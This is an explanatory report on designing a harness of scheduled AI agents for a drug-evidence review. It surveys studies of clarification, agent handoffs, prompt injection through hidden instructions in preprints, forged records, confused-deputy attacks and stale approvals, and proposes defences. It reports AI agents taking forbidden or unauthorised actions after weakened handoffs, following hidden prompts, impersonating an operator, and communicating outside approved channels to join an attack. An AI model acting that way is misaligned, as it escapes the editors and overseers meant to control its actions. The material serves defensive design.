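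The most thorough test of this skill is Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Annotators took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each. The agents could question a simulated person, who revealed a detail only if asked about it. To complete a task, an agent had to clear up every gap.

With complete information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% and GPT-5.3-Codex 5%. Claude found 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%.

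Asking about everything wouldn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many gaps as Claude in the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. If the drug review's agents did the same, nearly two thirds of the questions the editor read would be irrelevant.

These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones are probably better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. Those scores may not be on the same scale as the April pass rates, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap has closed. Trinh and colleagues also improved a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions, and what it learned in one kind of task carried over to the other. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from training that rewards agents for finishing without help.

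When Claude could read only the description of a database task and couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Most questions come up during the work, and the editor isn't there to answer them when the agent runs at 6 a.m. on Monday. The agent has to save each question, leave the claim it concerns unchanged and carry on with the rest of the run.

### Cases that always go to a person

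Some cases should bypass the formula. In the drug review, these go to the editor however confident the agents are:

- Publishing a new version, or withdrawing a claim that is already public.
- A change that reverses a conclusion or adds a serious side effect. If a mistake here costs $100,000, the editor is the cheaper choice above 0.18%, and no agent can prove that its error rate is lower than that.
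- Any action that a binding condition still forbids.
- Changes to the agents' instructions, permissions or schedule, or to the values of L, c and d. An agent that can lower L can decide for itself that it no longer needs checking.
- A kind of case the review hasn't seen before, such as the first trial in children. Past error rates don't apply to it.
- Text in a paper that looks like an instruction to an AI agent.
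- A disagreement between the lead agent and a specialist that remains after one exchange.

The harness should detect as many of these cases as possible from simple facts, such as which field of a claim has changed, because an agent that misses a problem won't escalate it.

The list must also stay short. If it covers half of the weekly changes, the editor will have little time for the cases that the formula escalates.

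### Loops and unanswered requests

Agents can pass an escalation back and forth without resolving it. For example, the lead agent asks the statistics agent whether two trials can be combined, the statistics agent replies that this depends on a clinical judgment, and the lead agent rephrases the question and asks again. Ten rounds at $2 each cost as much as asking the editor, and repeating the question is unlikely to help the specialist catch what it missed the first time.

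AgentAsk (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a module that inserts short questions when one agent passes work to another. In training, the module gained a point for a question that settled the matter and lost one if the same handoff needed another question. It also lost points for asking often. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks, while adding less than 10% to cost and delay. The gain is modest, but it shows that a few questions can be worth the added cost and delay.

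For the drug review, a hard limit is simpler than training. Each case gets a number, and the harness records which agents have already seen it. A specialist can receive a case once and return it once with a request for missing information. After that, the case can only go to the editor. The agents can't get around the limit by opening a new case about the same claim, because the harness compares claim numbers.

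There seems to be little research on unanswered requests, though they are bound to occur in a system that runs without supervision. The most important setting is what the agent does by default when the editor doesn't reply. It should keep the current version of the claim in place and note that a change is pending. It should never treat silence as approval, however many weeks have passed.

The next run must also load the pending question. Otherwise, agents that run weekly will raise the same problem each time, and an editor who is away for a month will return to four versions of one question. If the agents find new evidence, they should add it to the existing request instead of opening another.

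Waiting can do harm. If a new trial reports deaths linked to the drug, leaving the old claim untouched until Wednesday could be worse than a hasty edit. The agents can immediately add a visible warning to the claim, since someone can easily remove it, and send the editor an urgent message outside the weekly list. If there is no reply within a day, the harness should contact a second person the editor named in advance. Routine requests can wait for the editor's next session, but the harness should show the oldest ones first, because an agent without a reply can't tell whether the editor disagrees or hasn't looked.

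## What a handoff between agents must contain

When the lead agent sends a trial to the statistics agent, the statistics agent has to work from the handoff because it hasn't seen the search, the screening notes or the editor's earlier decisions. A readable, accurate summary can still be a bad handoff if it mentions a problem without making clear that the problem forbids an action.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented company that wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the required security approval is missing. Its handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway, because the handoff no longer presents the approval as a condition for sending it.

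### How a requirement turns into advice

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 test episodes with tasks such as sharing restricted documents, exporting customer data and changing audit logs. Each task included an action that wasn't allowed because a condition hadn't been met. One model call reviewed the full task and identified the condition, a second wrote a handoff, and a third (the executor) read the handoff and chose an action. The executor couldn't see the full policy or whether anyone had granted approval.

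In every episode, the reviewer had identified the condition correctly, so anything lost afterwards was lost in the handoff. The researchers used five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of six configurations. They compared passing the condition on directly with ten ways of changing it in the handoff. The table shows six of the ten.

| How the handoff treated the condition | Episodes | Condition deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
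|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out (ownership deferral) | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened it over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortened it but kept fixed fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Cited an earlier exception as a precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |

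"Deactivated" means the handoff weakened or dropped the condition, so it no longer held back the action. Shortening over several steps deactivated the condition almost every time, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. Perhaps a vague summary encourages the executor less than a note that presents the approval as a formality for someone else to handle.

A handoff can also deactivate a condition before any failure is visible. In a separate test of summaries, a light summary deactivated the condition in 25% of cases but led to no forbidden actions, so checking only the actions would have missed the problem. An ordinary two-step handoff deactivated the condition every time, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of cases.

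These rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers deliberately steered the models towards each kind of handoff. The models also did the "several steps" of shortening within a single response. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so once a requirement had become a caveat, it was partly following instructions by going ahead. A real agent could often check the policy itself.

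The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely by model. Across all the main conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning did so in 58.3% of episodes. Reasoning didn't reliably prevent these choices. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 chose the forbidden action in 17.6% of episodes with reasoning and in none without it.

### Repairing the handoff

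Sun and colleagues then ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two executor set-ups. The executor recognized the condition only 6.2% of the time and chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The researchers next added four pieces of information: the stop status, the prerequisite for going ahead, the owner who can settle the matter, and a fallback the agent may carry out in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

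The stop status, or stop label, reduced forbidden actions the most. In another test, the researchers generated new handoffs and added only one of the four pieces to each. Forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero with the stop label alone, to 10.9% with the fallback, and to 21.9% with the owner. Naming the prerequisite lowered the rate only to 73.4%.

The difference makes sense because "Security approval is missing" only describes a situation, which an agent can treat as background, while "Do not send" specifies what to do about it. The executor's instructions probably made the difference larger, because they called for a safe alternative whenever the handoff contained an explicit stop.

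An agent that knows it must stop also needs to know whom to ask, what would allow it to continue, and what it can usefully do while it waits.

The researchers also tried changing the executor's instructions without repairing the damaged handoffs. When they told it to check for visible authorization before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter instructions reduced them to zero, as did showing the executor the result of a permission lookup. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated condition, because the check affects the executor's decision without changing the handoff.

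For a single task, that may be good enough. But in the drug review, later runs may read the same saved handoff, and an agent without the check could act on it. The harness should check permission before every change to a claim. If it finds a condition missing from a handoff, it should correct the saved copy.

### Invented rules and unprotected facts

Handoffs can also contain rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for such rules in summaries that two open-weight models wrote for their successors. It found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI models that confirmed the cases read only the summaries flagged by a simple rule-based filter.

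Chu then replaced the false approvals with neutral filler and ran the successor agents again. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The test wasn't planned, so it needs repeating. The evidence that false restrictions changed what successors did was weaker still.

Most of the false restrictions in the development data arose after the agent had guessed that an action needed approval and later treated that guess as a rule. In the drug review, every permission or restriction should have a recorded origin, such as an editor's decision with its date, and the harness should reject any that lacks one.

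Restrictions on how someone may use a fact are lost much more easily than the fact itself. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 invented scenarios in which private information came with restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". It scored how well the facts and the restrictions survived, with 1 meaning word for word. In free-text summaries with no length limit, the restrictions scored about 0.80. When summaries were capped at 25 words, the restrictions dropped to about 0.57, while the facts survived almost completely.

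The wording of the limit also mattered. When a handoff contained a vague phrase such as "use discretion", the next agent revealed the private information in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. With an explicit constraint, the rate was below 15% for all three models. The study is about privacy, but handoffs in a literature review can fail in the same way. A summary of a trial will nearly always include the patient numbers, but it can easily omit the warning not to use them yet.

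### What else goes wrong between agents

To classify such errors more generally, Lin and colleagues, who developed the clarification module AgentAsk, had annotators examine messages between agents in 824 execution logs. They found four main types of error, which the table below illustrates with examples from the drug review. The last column shows how often one question from AgentAsk settled the problem in separate test runs.

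| Error | Share | Example | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong result travels on as fact | 36.8% | The handoff gives 83 hospital admissions instead of 38 | 75.4% |
| Data gap: a necessary detail is missing | 29.1% | The handoff omits that all patients were under 75 | 82.5% |
| Referential drift: agents use a term differently | 27.3% | One agent counts "12 months" from the start of treatment, another from the end | 58.3% |
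| Capability gap: the task goes to an unsuitable agent | 6.8% | The lead agent asks the screening agent to combine trial results | 49.5% |

The share of each error type depends on the task. In the test runs on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, data gaps were the most common error at 36.8%, and signal corruption made up 30.9%. Nobody seems to have counted these errors in literature reviews.

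Referential drift may be hard to settle because both agents act as if they already agree. Defining terms in the handoff is better than relying on someone to ask. The vendor example at the start of this section doesn't fit any of the four types very well, since the handoff included the approval and its facts were correct.

An inexpensive model can ask the clarification questions. AgentAsk's small trained model raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 points in four multi-agent systems. The 4.69 figure in the paper's abstract matches a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions. On one mathematics test, using GPT-5 brought accuracy to 95.1% and added 34% to the cost, while using the small model brought it to 94.9% and added 4.9%. Delays varied more than the abstract suggests, and grew by as much as 19% in one test.

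The best-known older classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. An early version drew on just over 200 logs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares of failures as 41.8% for poor specifications, 36.9% for misalignment between agents, and 21.3% for failures to verify the work. The collection has since grown to 1,642 logs from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

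MAST distinguishes an agent that withholds information from one that goes ahead without asking about an ambiguity. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied these categories to its own agents and found withholding in 0.8% of cases and failure to ask in 6.8%. These figures come from only one system, but they suggest giving the receiving agent a clear duty to ask, as well as telling the sender to be thorough.

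MAST's failure categories come from agents that shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of these failures, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when every agent has a private context, while others, such as distortion of a task's scope, get worse. The drug review falls in between, because its agents share a record but not their contexts.

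In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 94.9% contained a failure to recover from an error. But 91.2% of successful debates also contained errors. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%, while a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

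In a study of debates between open-weight models, Pitre and colleagues found that failures on two sets of multi-step questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when agents could retrieve documents, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. They note that work passed through files and memory may fail in other ways. Still, the results are a good reason to include sources the receiver can open in a handoff, and to give the receiver room in its response to object that the question itself is wrong.

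### Free text, fixed fields or the whole history

Free-text handoffs are the easiest to set up, and they can hold information that nobody planned for. Apart from lost conditions, their main weakness is that agents tend to base each summary on the previous one.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compares a single agent with a chain of agents on 56 small text games whose rules the players had to work out. The single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

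A new agent did as well as the single player when it received the complete record of earlier rounds, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from writing notes based on other notes. In the games where the loss was largest, letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% to 82% of it, with notes of the same length.

Asking the agent writing the handoff to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open changed little. Fixed fields can't make an agent pass on a pattern it hasn't noticed, though they can make it pass on a condition it knows about.

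Fixed fields work well for known conditions. Sun and colleagues found no forbidden actions when a shortened handoff kept its fields, although 27.8% of those handoffs still weakened the condition. Wang and colleagues added a list of who may receive each private fact, and the two main models leaked nothing in 48 tests each. However, the researchers had filled in the list from the correct answers. When they deliberately used a wrong list, leaks returned in 44 of 48 tests, as many as with no restriction.

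Passing on the whole history avoids these losses but gives the receiver far more to read. Suppose a Monday transcript is 100,000 tokens long and the source checker receives 12 drafts separately. Sending the transcript with each draft would take 1.2 million tokens, compared with 6,000 for 500-token handoffs. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that is $3.60 a week instead of two cents. This is affordable, but the longer context makes the source checker less accurate, and the checker would no longer be independent of the reasoning behind each draft.

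An agent that can read the full text may still break the rules in it. In a control test by Wang and colleagues, a single agent that could read every restriction leaked more often than agents that received explicit rules in a handoff.

One study, "Handoff Debt", which Liu summarizes, compares handoff formats directly. Coding agents took over unfinished tasks with the raw history, free notes, structured notes, or only the code. Any kind of handoff material saved them work, but it had less effect on whether they solved the task, and the effect varied by model. These results don't establish which format is best. For the drug review, it seems sensible to combine fixed fields for conditions and permissions with a little free text and links to the record for anything else. Like any summary of the review, the free text should be written from the record each time.

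### One trial, two handoffs

Suppose that on Monday 12 October 2026, the screening agent finds a new trial, number 96, that bears on claim 87, which is about hospital admissions. Confidence in the claim is still moderate because it rests on a single trial, number 12, with 821 patients. Trial 96 adds 800 patients and has a similar result, so it would normally justify a higher rating.

But the journal has published an expression of concern, which is a public warning about a possible problem with an article. In this case, the concern is how the researchers assigned patients to the two groups. Under the editor's rules, such a trial must not change a claim until the editor has checked it. The lead agent nevertheless sends this to the statistics agent:

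> Trial 96 supports claim 87. In it, 38 of 402 patients on the drug went into hospital, compared with 60 of 398 on placebo. The journal has raised a concern about how patients were assigned to groups, which the editor may want to look at. Please combine trial 96 with trial 12 and draft the update.

The facts in this handoff are all correct, but the phrase "may want to look at" turns a requirement into a suggestion, and following the last sentence would break the rule. The statistics agent combines the trials and drafts a new rating: "High: two trials with 1,621 patients."

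The editor still has to approve the draft, but it arrives as one of 12 changes and looks like a routine improvement. The result barely changes. In trial 12, 10.0% of patients on the drug and 15.4% on placebo were admitted to hospital, compared with 9.7% and 15.2% in both trials combined. The rating would cause the harm, because every later run would start from a claim that seems firmly established.

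The next version uses fixed fields and keeps the condition.

| Field | Handoff for trial 96 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Calculate how trial 96 would affect claim 87 if the editor accepts it |
| Scope | Hospital admissions over 12 months in adults under 75; no other outcomes |
| Evidence and provenance | 38 of 402 on the drug, 60 of 398 on placebo (trial 96, journal version, p. 7; entered by the screening agent, 12 October). Expression of concern: journal notice, 8 October |
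| Uncertainty | If the assignment wasn't random, the groups may have differed from the start and the result may be unusable. If it was, the trial supports the claim |
| Condition 14: status | STOP. Trial 96 must not change claim 87 or its rating |
| Condition 14: prerequisite | The editor checks the expression of concern and records a decision |
| Condition 14: owner | The editor |
| Condition 14: fallback | Leave claim 87 as it is and add a note that trial 96 awaits a check |
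| Permitted actions | Read both trials; calculate results with and without trial 96; save them as provisional |
| Deadline | 11 a.m. on 12 October, an hour before the run must stop |
| Expected return | Both results, any doubts, the work left undone and the state of condition 14 |

The uncertainty field contains two possible explanations because a number such as "70% confident" wouldn't show what the doubt is about. *LProp* (2026), which studies how uncertainty passes between an agent's steps, similarly argues that a score alone leaves out the alternatives a later step needs if it has to revise the judgment. Without this field, doubts tend to get lost. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a chain of agents that passed on facts, inferences and uncertain claims, and found that the final output stated all three with equal confidence.

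The lead agent should give only the number of condition 14, and the harness should copy the four lines on that condition word for word from the record. This keeps the lead agent from inventing or softening a condition. It resembles the control episodes of Sun and colleagues, in which the original condition went straight into the handoff and survived every time.

### The receiving agent's checks and its reply

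Before the statistics agent starts, ordinary code can check that every field has an entry, that the claim and trial numbers exist, and that condition 14 matches the current version in the record, since the editor may have lifted it. The code should also look up trial 96 and add any active condition missing from the handoff. This would have caught the bad handoff above if the screening agent had entered the condition in the record when it found the journal's notice. Forged or hostile messages need other protections.

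The statistics agent then makes the checks that code can't make as well. It opens page 7 and compares the numbers, checks whether both trials measured the same thing, and considers whether the task conflicts with the condition. If it finds that the 12 months in trial 96 began at the end of treatment, but the handoff doesn't show which starting point claim 87 uses, it can send the case back once with a question.

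A question for the lead agent should be specific enough to check. For example, the lead agent can open trial 12 to find out whether "12 months" in claim 87 starts with the first dose or the last. If it starts with the first dose, the statistics agent knows that the two trials don't cover the same period. If asked only whether the handoff is complete, the lead agent would probably just say yes. A question about the expression of concern would have to go to the editor, because another agent's opinion can't satisfy condition 14.

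The statistics agent might return this:

> For claim 87, the result is 10.0% on the drug and 15.4% on placebo with trial 12 alone, and 9.7% and 15.2% with trial 96 added. Both results are provisional. I have a new concern that combining the trials may be wrong, because trial 12 counts 12 months from the first dose and trial 96 counts them from the last. I have not changed claim 87 or its rating. The STOP under condition 14 is still active, and the editor hasn't recorded a decision. The next step is the editor's.

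The reply repeats the condition because the harness may have compacted the lead agent's context since the case was sent. It also lists what the agent left undone, so that the lead agent doesn't mistake a finished calculation for a finished update. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent hides uncertainty by passing on only its final decision. Here the new doubt about the 12 months is at least as important as the percentages.

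The lead agent compares the reply with the expected return and puts one question on the editor's list, with the journal's notice and both results attached. The harness separately checks every attempt to save and, while condition 14 is active, rejects any change to claim 87 that cites trial 96, even if an agent treats the change as allowed.

On Wednesday, the editor can accept the trial, exclude it, or wait for the journal to finish its investigation. Accepting it lifts condition 14, and the harness records the editor's name, the date and the reason. Before combining the trials, the statistics agent must still resolve the difference in the 12 months. If the editor waits, the condition stays in force and next Monday's run loads it again.

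## Limiting authority and untrusted content in handoffs

The handoff for trial 96 lists what the statistics agent may do, but a list in a message doesn't stop the agent from doing other things. If it runs under the same login as the lead agent, it can also change claims, which it doesn't need to do for a calculation.

Even a careful handoff can carry text that neither agent wrote, because the agents read papers, registry entries and journal notices by strangers, and some of that text ends up in their notes to each other. Prompt injection occurs when an agent mistakes a passage in such material for an instruction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, notes that the user's wishes, harmless content and hostile text can all reach a model in one stream.

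### Instructions hidden in preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identifies 18 of these manuscripts. Some of the instructions were just requests for a positive review, while others contained a detailed framework for judging the paper.

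The count of 18 came from searches for typical phrases, which would miss other wordings. Authors can also remove the text once peer review is over, so its absence from a journal article doesn't mean the preprint never contained it.

A person looking at the page may not notice hidden text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers whose visible text differed from the text that software extracts from the file. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes a detector for PDFs and web pages that treats any such mismatch as a sign of hidden content, then checks whether that content looks like a prompt. The paper also cites experiments in which hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of AI-written reviews.

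The drug review could encounter such text even if nobody is targeting the review. A sentence written for a journal's AI reviewer also reaches the screening agent, because both read the same file. It also pushes the agents' judgments in a harmful direction, since they help judge how much to trust each trial.

### From one paper to the published review

Suppose a preprint of trial 97 arrives on Monday 19 October, containing a hidden instruction for AI readers to describe the study as rigorous. The screening agent only has to decide whether the trial is relevant, but it follows the instruction and adds to its note that the trial is well conducted.

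The lead agent sees only another agent's opinion, not the hidden sentence behind it, and uses that opinion to draft a higher confidence rating. The source checker confirms that the patient numbers match the paper. The draft reaches the editor as one of 12 changes. If the editor approves it, the published review will present the trial authors' praise of their own work as an independent judgment.

A filter that looks for commands can catch this only before the screening agent writes its note, because the note contains no command, just an ordinary false statement.

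The review therefore needs protection at each step. Before any agent opens a paper, the harness can compare the visible text with the extracted text and set aside files that don't match. The screening agent's handoff format can have fields for relevance and quoted passages but none for opinions about quality. The harness can mark the quoted passages as outside text, and the lead agent's instructions can require it to treat marked text only as evidence.

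Marking untrusted text is easy but unreliable, because the model still reads that text together with its instructions. The rule that every quality judgment must quote a passage protects better, provided the source checker confirms that the passage comes from the trial's methods section. A model that based its rating on a hidden sentence would then have no suitable passage to quote.

Some developers also have a program reword outside text before other agents see it, which can break up a hidden instruction. Reid and colleagues list this among their controls. In the drug review, though, rewording could soften a condition or drop an age limit, so the source checker still needs the original passage.

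### False records are harder to stop than commands

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when a strong model leaves the reading to a weaker one. They put forged records into a store of files about invented facts. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. A lead agent then had to answer a question from the store, either by searching it or by sending another agent to search it.

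In one test with Anthropic's Claude Code, the store held five forged documents. Claude Opus 5 gave the false answer in 1 of 180 trials when it searched the files itself, in 75 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for it, and in none when a second copy of Opus did the searching. Openly worded instructions to AI readers failed in every set-up where Wang and Mannby tried them.

The paper's title overstates the result somewhat, because Haiku made 136 errors when it worked alone and Opus stopped a good share of them. Having a strong model read the files doesn't fully protect against forgeries either. When another forgery had neither warning sign, Opus read the files itself and still gave the false answer in 175 of 180 trials. The invented facts also made the task harder than a real medical one would be, because a model that already knows a drug may doubt a strange claim about it.

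Haiku, the weaker agent, often left warning signs out of its reports. Opus detected the forgery's missing origin every time it opened the file, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports included this warning. Opus gave the false answer in 22% of cases where the report included the warning and 64% where it didn't. With a different forgery, leaving out the warning made no clear difference, so the omission can't fully explain the false answers.

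Giving the lead model the original source helped the most. In a simulated chain, a misled agent reported to one of five lead models, which repeated the agent's error in 751 of 757 trials. When the lead models also received the source, they made no errors in 780 trials.

In a smaller test, a working agent product made 15 errors in 40 trials without any defence. Requiring the reading agent to quote the original record reduced the errors to 3. Using a checker warned only that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1, and having the lead agent read the record itself reduced them to zero. These differences are too small to rank the three defences, but a warning takes only a sentence, so the editor may as well include one.

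For the drug review, the lead agent should therefore see the passage behind every proposed change as well as the screening agent's account of it. The editor should also be careful about using a cheaper screening model, which may be good at sorting relevant papers from irrelevant ones but still miss signs that a paper is unreliable.

### Narrow permissions for each task

An agent with few permissions can sometimes get a more privileged agent to do what it can't do itself. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Suppose the screening agent reads a paper that falsely states that trial 12 has been retracted. The screening agent can't change a trial's status, but it can ask the lead agent to, and the lead agent may comply because the request comes from another agent in the same system. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the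 authority of whoever prompts them.

They propose narrowing authority at every handoff, so that an agent never receives more than the task requires or the sender has. The harness should also check a request against something other than the message itself. In this case, it could require the publisher's notice before accepting a retraction.

In the drug review, the permissions might look like this:

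| Agent or program | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Screening agent | The week's papers and trial registries | Screening notes |
| Statistics agent | The trials named in its handoff | Provisional results |
| Source checker | Drafts and the sources they cite | Check results |
| Lead agent | The record, quoted passages and specialists' replies | Proposed changes and warnings |
| Publishing program | Changes approved by the editor | The public review |

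No agent that reads papers can publish, and the program that publishes doesn't use a language model that a prompt injection could mislead. A successful injection could still produce a bad proposal, but that proposal couldn't reach doctors without the editor's approval.

This separation would backfire if it kept the lead agent from seeing the evidence, because that arrangement did badly in Wang and Mannby's tests. An agent can read a passage fairly safely if it can only make proposals, because the danger comes from being able to both read outside text and publish.

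Permissions should also expire. The statistics agent could have access to trials 12 and 96 until its 11 a.m. deadline. If the lead agent crashes and starts a second statistics agent, the first one loses its access at 11 even if nobody notices that it is still running. But an agent may need a third trial for a comparison, or ten more minutes, and the harness has to handle that request or leave the work unfinished.

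### Separate identities

Each running agent needs its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it. If all the agents share one account, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a change.

Letting agents use the editor's login would be even worse, because the harness couldn't distinguish the editor lifting condition 14 from an agent lifting it. Separate accounts take some work, because someone has to create them, limit them and close them when they are no longer needed.

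A message can carry false authority even without a stolen login. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that ran for 23 days with one human operator. Its specialist agents had a tool for asking the operator questions. The tool put each question into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it, so a specialist could effectively impersonate the operator.

The main agent pointed out the flaw after noticing odd patterns in its conversations. Brady confirmed it and replaced the tool with structured return values, so that a specialist could report only through its reply. Brady selected this single case from his own system, so it doesn't show that agents generally find such flaws. But it is a good reason to check which channel a message arrives through as well as what it contains.

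The channel a message arrives through matters especially in a scheduled system. Springdrift checks text typed by the operator less strictly than input from email or the scheduler, which is sensible because the operator may want to discuss suspicious text. But if a specialist's message is mistaken for the operator's, it may get the lighter checks too. In the drug review, only the editor's approval page should be able to create an editor's decision.

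Giving agents separate identities also doesn't isolate them if they can still communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages outside approved channels, and about 700 had joined the attack. The drug review's agents share a record, so they could pass messages through any free-text note in it. This is another reason to log what each agent reads.

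### How well the defences work together

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. The defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters on everything entering or leaving an agent, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor that looked for unusual communication. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variations of each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

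| Where the attack entered | Instructions to the agents only | Best single defence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 8.4% (filters) | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 43% | 9.5% (filters) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
| Coordination by the lead agent | 28% | 4.5% (monitor) | 3.4% |

Attacks succeeded most easily through documents, which are also the main input to a literature review. Filters helped most against these attacks. Limiting each agent's tools by role reduced the success rate of document attacks only from 43% to 34%, but it stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Role limits therefore mainly reduce the damage after an agent has been misled.

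Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The second figure doesn't quite fit their other results, because averaging the last column over the 14 kinds of attack gives about 3.2%. The large effect of signatures is also a little surprising. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already followed a hidden instruction can still sign the resulting message. The record of origins may explain part of the improvement.

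The table uses the highest success rate among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. These models are old by now, and newer ones may resist more of these attacks. But the list of attacks was fixed, and a real attacker can keep adjusting. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task, which wouldn't matter in a weekly review. False alarms matter more, because the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content and at that rate would stop about one of the week's 50 papers. The harness should hold flagged papers for the editor, since discarding them would lose about six relevant papers a year.

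Stricter checks can interrupt much more work than that. Springdrift's safety system changed or rejected 37% of the 4,835 items it evaluated. Brady says the rate was high partly because he was still adjusting the thresholds during development. A review with two hours of human time a week couldn't function if a third of its steps needed attention.

### Permission can go out of date

Suppose the editor approves a new wording of a claim on Wednesday, and the publishing program is due to run on Friday. On Thursday, a journal retracts the trial behind the claim. The approval is genuine and hasn't expired, but the facts the editor relied on have changed.

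Programmers call this a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that it is difficult for agents because they mix planning, reading and acting over many steps, and lack the usual ways to join a check and an action so that nothing can happen between them. With scheduled agents, days may pass between the check and the action.

Giving a permission an expiry date solves only part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission can remain valid after its task is finished, or expire while the task still needs it. An action that was acceptable at the first step may also no longer be acceptable by the fiftieth, after several handoffs.

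In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 5 of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did, so a shorter expiry time would not have helped.

The proposed solution is to check authority at the moment of action and tie each approval to one exact effect. Before publishing, the drug review's harness would check that the text is identical to what the editor approved, that the sources haven't changed, that no condition forbids the change, and that the editor hasn't withdrawn the approval. Each approval could be used only once. The check and the publication have to happen as a single operation, or the facts could change between them.

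Agents can't be trusted to check for themselves whether an action is still authorised. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five agent set-ups mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions when nothing alerted them to a change, even when they could have found it by checking. The service responsible for carrying out the action was able to refuse it.

Rechecking an approved change doesn't always require another approval request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests tire people out and encourage them to grant broad approvals that the system saves. In the drug review, code can make the comparisons without involving the editor. If one in 20 approved changes failed this check, the editor would get about 31 repeat requests a year.

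A mistake of this kind is harder to undo when another organisation is involved. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with a seller's agent. Partway through, the buyer corrects the spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer can't simply cancel the deal and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

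### When the specialist belongs to someone else

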